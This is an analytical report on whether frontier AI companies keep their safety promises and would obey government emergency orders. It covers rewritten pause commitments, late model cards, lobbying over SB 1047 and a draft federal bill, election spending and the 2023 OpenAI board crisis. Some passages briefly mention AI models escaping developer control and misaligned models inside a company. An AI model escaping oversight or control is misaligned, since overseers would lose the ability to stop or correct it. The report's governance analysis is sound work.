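Under the grading rule, even OpenAI's 83% is weak evidence of integrity, because the promises were vague and the companies supplied all the documentation. The zeros on individual items are more useful than the total scores, because an official could take the list to each company and ask privately what it does about insider threats.

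### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Companies made more specific promises in May 2024, when 16 of them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The list later grew to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. The companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a framework explaining how it would do this, but eight of the 20 had not published one.

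According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government safety institutes took part in testing. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat competitors by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model, at the time. Three weeks later Google published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager". The card included little about outside testing. A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

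Google also declined to confirm whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, it finally told Time that it had shared the model with the institute after the release.

On August 29 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British lawmakers of several parties, among them the former defense secretary Des Browne. The lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the government agencies and other outside testers of each model, with dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by UK AISI, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This was true, but it did not address the timing, which was a large part of the complaint.

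Google's best defense is that it first released the model as a "preview". If a preview does not count as "deploying" the model, Google still had time to finish its assessment and its report. The lawmakers asked for a definition of "deploy", so they evidently thought the text left room for this reading. But their own reading, that a preview is a deployment, is more sensible, because the public is exposed to a model's risks from the day it can use the model, whatever the company calls the release. The Seoul promise, as Nolan describes it, was to disclose whether institutes took part, not to give them a model before release. The late and thin reporting therefore looks like a broken promise, while UK AISI's late access was disappointing but does not.

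This makes the case moderate evidence against Google. Journalists established what happened, Google itself confirmed the embarrassing part, and nobody has offered a good excuse for the delay. The only doubt is over what Google promised, since the commitment set no deadline and did not define "deploy". Google later gave UK AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, a change that the embarrassment may have prompted.

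That spring, Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's argument was reasonable, at least under the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best. Google could not easily have made the same argument, because it advertised its model as better than everyone else's.

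### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

The promises that would matter most in an emergency are those to stop, and companies have mostly put them in their own safety policies. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI. (California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such policies, too.)

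Under Anthropic's policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, for instance in helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. Anthropic originally wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

The original 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version made this exception much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that this clause sat in a footnote and made all of the commitments conditional in principle.

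Anthropic also made smaller changes, which it lists in its history of the policy. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Reporting a lapse that no outsider would have noticed is a good sign, although the company risked little by doing so. In May 2025 Anthropic amended another footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It called the revision minor, but made it in the same month it first had to implement that standard.

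In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It also turned a requirement to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by foreign states into a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, politicians had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the highest safeguards alone. It also argued, as Williams and Freund recount, that if it paused while others did not, less careful developers would take the lead. And it conceded that the old rules gave it a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would be so expensive.

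On February 10, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. The new policy removed that threshold, along with the duty to make a case that the risks beyond it were acceptable. There is no evidence that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and it published a report on the model's risks anyway. Even so, a government would be unwise to let a company alone decide whether an emergency rule applies to it.

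In return, Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections whatever its rivals do, to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to grade itself publicly on safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. It clarified in a later revision that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it did not promise to pause.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the rewrite a broken commitment, and that some now think no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund were also unhappy with it at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. This defense is reasonable but rather bleak, since it implies that nobody should have relied on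 the promise. Williams and Freund also fault Anthropic for not correcting people who took the promise to be binding, the same mistake that companies made after Bletchley.

The rewrite is weak evidence of bad faith, because the promise had an escape clause and the competitive pressure is real. It is much better evidence that competition may lead a company to abandon a promise to stop that it made alone, even when that company did the most to popularize such promises.

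### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI had made the same kind of change ten months earlier. Its Preparedness Framework used to promise that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it said that it would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). The change for high-risk models may be partly relabeling, since a dangerous model with good enough safeguards might have counted as medium risk on the old scale, but the exception for rivals' releases is a real retreat. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may relax its requirements in response to a rival only if the overall level of risk does not increase, though OpenAI would make that judgment itself.

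OpenAI explained the update mostly as a way to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also describes stronger requirements for reducing those risks and clearer guidance for staff, and in it OpenAI promised to publish reports on its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the developers' safety work, agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was better organized and took the risk of misaligned models inside the company more seriously. But he thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

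### The AI Safety Index

Google DeepMind and Meta have also backed away from promises to pause, according to the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The index's reviewers describe a pattern in which developers treat strict rules as optional if their competitors do not follow similar ones.

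The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, each grading only the areas they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
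|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |

Among the other four, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek (also Chinese) and the French company Mistral failed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its fears. A less worried panel might well have given higher grades, particularly for existential safety. Mistral objected that the approach penalizes companies that publish their model weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. Some of the indicators are also questionable. Companies get credit for answering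 the institute's own survey, which rewards cooperation with the grader, and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which rewards a political opinion. Outsiders can't correct for any of this, because the reviewers chose their own weightings and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that they are telling the truth. The index and the White House study both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, but this agreement is less reassuring because both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Both would overrate a company that made its safety work sound better than it was.

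The index's grades are also of limited use for judging trust, because they measure the quality of a company's practices, not whether it kept its word. Anthropic got the highest grade for its safety framework even though one reviewer believed that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A government that used the grades to measure reliability would credit Anthropic for the document in which it withdrew its promise. The index's details are more useful. For example, the reviewers found that xAI's policy has thresholds but no procedure connecting a breach to a release decision, and that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group.

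### Emergency instructions

Suppose officials tell a developer to take a model offline by six o'clock and keep it offline until they approve its return. The company has to follow this order exactly, whereas a mission order would let it choose how to meet the goal. Whether the company will comply depends on whether its earlier promises failed and, if so, how.

If a developer has broken a precise promise, officials have to consider that it might agree to shut down a model and then do so late or only in part. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the closest example here, and it took five months for the public to learn when UK AISI had received the model. In an emergency, officials would need to know within minutes whether the developer had complied. They should arrange in advance for someone else, such as the cloud company that runs the servers, to confirm that the model is off. This would also reduce how much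 they need to trust the developer.

A company that rewrites its promises openly is easier to deal with, because officials learn of the change before they have to rely on the old version. But each promise holds only until the next revision, and Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Officials could ask for a notice period before any change to the emergency terms takes effect. They should also treat the escape clauses as a sign of how companies may act. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to relax their rules if a rival went ahead, so either might shut a model down promptly and then press to restart it as competitors gained ground. If several companies' models share the same danger, each company would find it easier to obey an instruction given to all of them at once.

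Vague promises cause a different problem, because a company can follow an instruction in good faith and still leave the dangerous system running. An instruction to take a system "offline" might or might not cover previews, customers with special access and the copies that the company's own staff use. Past arguments over what counts as deployment and what counts as a frontier model suggest that the two sides may not mean the same thing by the word. This is the easiest of the problems to fix, since officials and companies can agree on definitions now and test them in a drill. Vagueness alone is weak evidence about a company's character, because governments helped draft many of these promises. A company's refusal to define its terms when asked would be more worrying.

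## Comparing what developers say about regulation with what they lobby for

A developer might promise officials its full cooperation in an emergency while asking lawmakers to limit what those officials could order. One way to check is to compare a developer's public statement about a rule with what it asked lawmakers to do about that rule, and ask whether a company that meant the statement would have made the request. Both have to concern the same rule because almost every developer says it favors regulation, and it can mean that and still think a particular bill is bad.

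Companies' public statements are easy to find, but evidence of their lobbying comes from leaks, freedom-of-information requests, published letters and campaign filings. The companies with the best-documented lobbying therefore aren't necessarily the ones that lobby hardest.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licenses. He also toured world capitals calling for global regulation. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had urged European officials to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, then still a draft.

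Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the EU's AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict rules on transparency and human oversight. That September, OpenAI sent officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself. The company recommended scrapping an amendment that would have put systems in the category if their output could pass for a human's, and it wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and hiring. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the outcome.

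Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI asks politicians to regulate it and boasts of its safety measures, but rejects proposals to make those measures the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a lot since then.

The White Paper was mostly about GPT-3 and its contemporaries, while Altman was talking about the most powerful systems. Somebody could sincerely believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that its successors would need a license. Altman's remark in London, also in May 2023, that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act is harder to excuse, though he soon withdrew it. The lobbying is very well documented, but it is weak evidence against OpenAI's integrity because Altman's public statements were too general for it to contradict and there is an innocent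 explanation.

One request in the White Paper would even have helped in an emergency. OpenAI wanted developers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first, which was a sensible request for delegated authority.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 allows a better comparison because it overlapped with promises the companies had just made. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The last requirement resembled a promise that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI had made in Seoul that May, though the bill would have made it legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September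 29, partly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for anything risky.

A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety policies and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it, preferring federal rules | Did not endorse it; asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
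| Anthropic | Asked for amendments in July; in August judged that the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before it passed |
| Google | Opposed it | Apparently took no public position of its own; trade groups it belongs to opposed it |
| Meta | Opposed it, largely because of its effect on models with published weights | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step once Newsom had signed |
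| xAI | Elon Musk said California should probably pass it | Apparently took no public position |

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 in a letter of August 21, 2024 to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. This partly helps OpenAI's case, since the company evidently did not object to the shutdown requirement itself. But Congress was not close to passing an equivalent, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rule for the time being. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, concluded more harshly that Altman supported regulation in general but opposed it once an actual bill was proposed.

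Still, OpenAI made much the same argument about SB 53 a year later. Consistently preferring one set of rules isn't hypocritical, even if it is convenient for a company that sells everywhere.

Anthropic's main objection to the early version of SB 1047 was that the state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred. After Wiener narrowed that power, Anthropic became more supportive of the bill but did not quite endorse it. The objection is relevant to emergency readiness because emergency powers are largely powers to act before harm occurs.

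A company's stance on a bill may reveal little about its conduct. Musk backed the toughest bill of the period, but his AI company later failed the AI Safety Index. Google opposed the same bill, yet it gave UK AISI earlier access to its models than most rivals did.

### Election spending

Since 2025, some of the argument over regulation has moved into elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties (Fortune, 2025). It favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

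Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to a filing reported by NOTUS. By the end of March 2026 the total was $75.5 million, nearly all of it from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. In April the network put the total for all its groups above $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The higher figure presumably includes money that the main committee's filing does not cover.

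The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic, a major backer, announced a $20 million donation in February 2026. Meta has also spent money, though *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a mid-2026 online tracker, lists only $1.9 million for Meta.

The two networks fought hardest over the 2026 congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

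AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats and gained little from it in November. Two groups linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the South Carolina Senate race, the most they spent on any competitive general election, and their candidate lost. The crypto industry ran a larger operation at the same time. According to White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, the side that the two industries backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the campaign against regulation, but most of the Republicans it backed seem to have lost as well.

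Anthropic says it wants stronger rules, and it has funded a network that campaigns for them. OpenAI's record is less clear. The company has long asked publicly for a national rulebook, and it is not among the main listed donors to a separate network that its president, Brockman, helped fund. But OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act when New York enacted it in December 2025, and Brockman's network then spent millions to keep one of the act's authors out of Congress. Brockman may simply disagree with his company, as he is entitled to, but an official would still want to know which of them would decide in an emergency. In October 2026 Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which was a comment on its effectiveness and not on whether it was wrong.

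Some of the money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to The Intercept's analysis of filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If so, it reflects badly on the network's candor, but it is weak evidence about any one developer.

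### The review window in the June 2026 order

On May 21, 2026, President Trump was due to sign an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand. Lennett (2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by prominent technology figures, including Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI czar until March and still advised the president. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, cites Politico's report that Trump rejected the order after speaking with Sacks.

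The revised order Trump signed on June 2 allowed the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer gave it to other "trusted partners", down from 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Sean Cooksey, one of its managing directors, considered the shorter window a minor win for the industry, because the rest of the order was substantially the same. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the order as reportedly watered down after lobbying.

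A shorter window reduces readiness, since testers learn less about how a model fails in one month than in three. A reasonable argument for the shorter window is that a long government review would have delayed the trusted partners, who were supposed to use early access to find and fix weaknesses in important systems.

None of this can be attributed to a particular company. The accounts name people who pressed Trump but not what each of them asked for, and they don't identify the "some industry officials" they mention. Musk comes closest to inconsistency, because he supported a binding state law in 2024 and then reportedly helped to hold up a voluntary federal scheme. But he may have objected to some other part of the order. The episode is better evidence about the government, which changed a national security measure overnight after some phone calls.

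### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a developer lobbying over emergency powers. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring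 to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

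A real emergency would probably meet the threshold. The procedure is the bigger worry, because officials would have to assemble a detailed case and persuade a judge while the model was still running. Colgan and colleagues found that courts are already the government's most realistic route against an unwilling company, so the draft might not slow federal officials much compared with today. But it would write that slow route into law and prevent states from using their own.

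Anthropic defended the draft as a version of proposals it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

Anthropic had reason to fear a broad power to block models. The government had cut off foreign access to the company's newest models that June, and the Pentagon had earlier labeled it a risk to the military's supply chain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. That seems about right, and the fear may well be justified. The draft is weak evidence about Anthropic's integrity, because the company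 never promised to support any particular blocking power and its motive is understandable. It is much more useful for predicting what would happen in an emergency. If officials ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model and it thought they were wrong, it would probably want a judge to review the order.

### Calls for regulation and the charge of "regulatory capture"

By the autumn of 2026, several developers were asking for federal rules. On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never supported such a federal mandate before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown in September, and in November he proposed legislation that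 would let the government block risky training.

Politicians drew opposite conclusions. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the biggest companies' "clamoring for regulation" and wanted Congress to act on their request. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of using fear to bring about state laws that hurt startups.

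Sacks's charge doesn't fit SB 53 well. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares the startups he was worried about. He is also not a neutral judge, since he reportedly helped stop the May order. Capture in the broader sense is a more serious possibility. Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators, required no license for those evaluators, and given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. An incumbent could easily comply with such rules, whether or not it designed them for that purpose.

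A company can believe that AI is dangerous and also want rules that suit its business, so it is more useful to look at what it still supports once a bill becomes less convenient than to ask about its motives. The federal bills now allow such a test. In September, OpenAI praised a version of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. If OpenAI still supports the audits when state laws are not overridden, its September endorsement will look more sincere. If it loses interest, it had probably accepted the audits in exchange for getting rid of state laws.

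There is already one reason to doubt that developers lobby for the regulation they say they support. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic presumably favored it. OpenAI may object to the frequency or to another state law, but it endorsed much the same idea at the federal level.

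No developer has clearly backed any of the three federal bills as they stood in early December. OpenAI supported parts of an earlier text, and Anthropic has its own draft to revise. The positions of Google, Meta and xAI are unclear.

### How much weight lobbying deserves

Opposing a badly drafted law is legitimate, and it is almost no evidence of how a company would behave in an emergency. An official who marks a company down for it is grading political agreement. Doing so would also lead companies to tell the government less, because they would expect to be punished for disagreeing.

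Opposition to powers that officials would need in an emergency differs from other opposition to regulation because it shows in advance where a company would resist. These are the powers to halt a model quickly, get technical evidence, be told about incidents, and decide when a system may restart. The grader still has to look at what the company offered instead. If a company objects that a shutdown power is too broad and proposes a narrower one that works within hours, it has probably thought seriously about emergencies. A company that offers only a slower procedure, or a federal law that doesn't exist yet, would leave officials less able to respond.

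Other evidence could help to separate principle from self-interest. The amendments a developer proposes to particular clauses are better evidence of its motives than a general complaint about innovation, and its private drafts are better evidence than its speeches. Support for a rule that would bind the developer but spare its rivals would be strong evidence of principle, but there seems to be no example of it.

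Lobbying is still the weakest of the six indicators. It shows what a company wants from the law more candidly than a published safety policy does, since companies spend real money on lobbying and often don't expect the public to read what they ask for. But the people who write a company's amendments are rarely the ones who would have to contain an agent, and the SB 1047 record gives little reason to think that a company's lobbying is related to how it would act in an emergency. A late incident report or a broken promise about testing is at least a sample of the conduct that officials would depend on. Lobbying is more useful for deciding what to negotiate. Before an emergency, officials could ask each company to put in writing which orders it would obey at once and which it would challenge in court.

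## Checking who controls the company: the 2023 OpenAI board crisis and after

A company's written promise to obey certain orders is useful only while the people who made it, or others who agree with them, are in charge. A government would delegate authority to an office, such as the chief executive or a safety committee, whose holders can lose their positions overnight. An assessor therefore has to know who holds the office, who can remove them, and whether the removal would last. OpenAI's directors removed the company's chief executive in November 2023, and he was reinstated within five days.

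### The board's powers

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as the governing body for all OpenAI activities, and said that the independent directors, who were the majority, held no equity. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

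Three directors left during 2023, leaving a board of six: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a forum copy of his sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it infeasible until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Although the bylaws had let the board remove Altman all along, its ability to do so in practice depended on which directors had recently left.

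### November 17 to 22

On Friday, November 17, at about noon in San Francisco, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call, after five to ten minutes' warning. They said in their announcement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to do its job. They gave no examples. Microsoft's executives learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, according to Axios. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, as did the director of research and two other researchers.

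On Saturday investors, including Microsoft, pressed for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but they missed the deadline for doing so. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that it fell through almost immediately because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

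On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati, who had replaced Altman, was by then trying to rehire him, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Shear soon threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

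By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologized for his part in the dismissal.

The directors agreed on Tuesday to take Altman back, and he was chief executive again by Wednesday, November 22. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

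### Whether officials were told

There seems to be no public evidence that anyone warned a government before the dismissal, or told one in the following days who was running the company. The later investigation faulted the directors for acting without notice to "key stakeholders", but OpenAI's summary does not name those stakeholders. If Microsoft got only a minute's notice, officials probably got none and followed events in the news.

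This was about two weeks after OpenAI took part in the Bletchley summit on working with governments. The silence was a gap in readiness, because an official with an urgent question that Sunday evening might have called Murati as she was losing the job, or Shear, who had barely started. It is not evidence of bad faith, since OpenAI had made no known promise to report a change of leadership.

### Evidence from the review and the trial

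The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, that its public statement gave its real reasons, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company. After receiving the findings, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

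OpenAI did not publish a full report on the review, which Taylor and Summers oversaw, and The New Yorker later reported that no written one existed. Outsiders therefore have only a summary from the company that had rehired Altman. However, Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor and Summers's independence.

Toner's account had a different emphasis. In May 2024 she said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, because the directors could have doubted what they were told about safety without thinking any product was dangerous. That doubt is more relevant to officials, who would also depend on Altman's word.

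More evidence emerged from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. Toner described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to a report from the trial, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

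Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In his earlier deposition, he had said that the memo was 52 pages long and that he sent it to the outside directors by disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he felt Altman would make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he considered Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that OpenAI was founded to build.

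The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. One passage concerned what Altman had said about a safety board's review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted in the deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had opposed it. He called the company board's process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

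Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of "misunderstandings", criticized how the board had handled his removal, and said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations. OpenAI dismissed Musk's suit as sour grapes from a competitor. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put Musk's claim at $150 billion. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so OpenAI won, but the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his board.

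Under the grading rule, the accusations are weak evidence about Altman's integrity toward overseers. What he told whom is still disputed, much of the memo is secondhand, and a mutual breakdown in trust could plausibly explain the accusations instead. An official should still give some weight to the fact that three people who had worked closely with him made much the same complaint under oath. The evidence about control is much stronger, because both sides agree that the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last.

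### Who can stop a release now

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit received about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%. The nonprofit controls the corporation through a special class of shares that gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them.

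The attorneys general set conditions for not objecting. One is that, on safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. An emergency halt would surely count as a safety issue, so directors who refused one to protect revenue would be breaking the company's charter.

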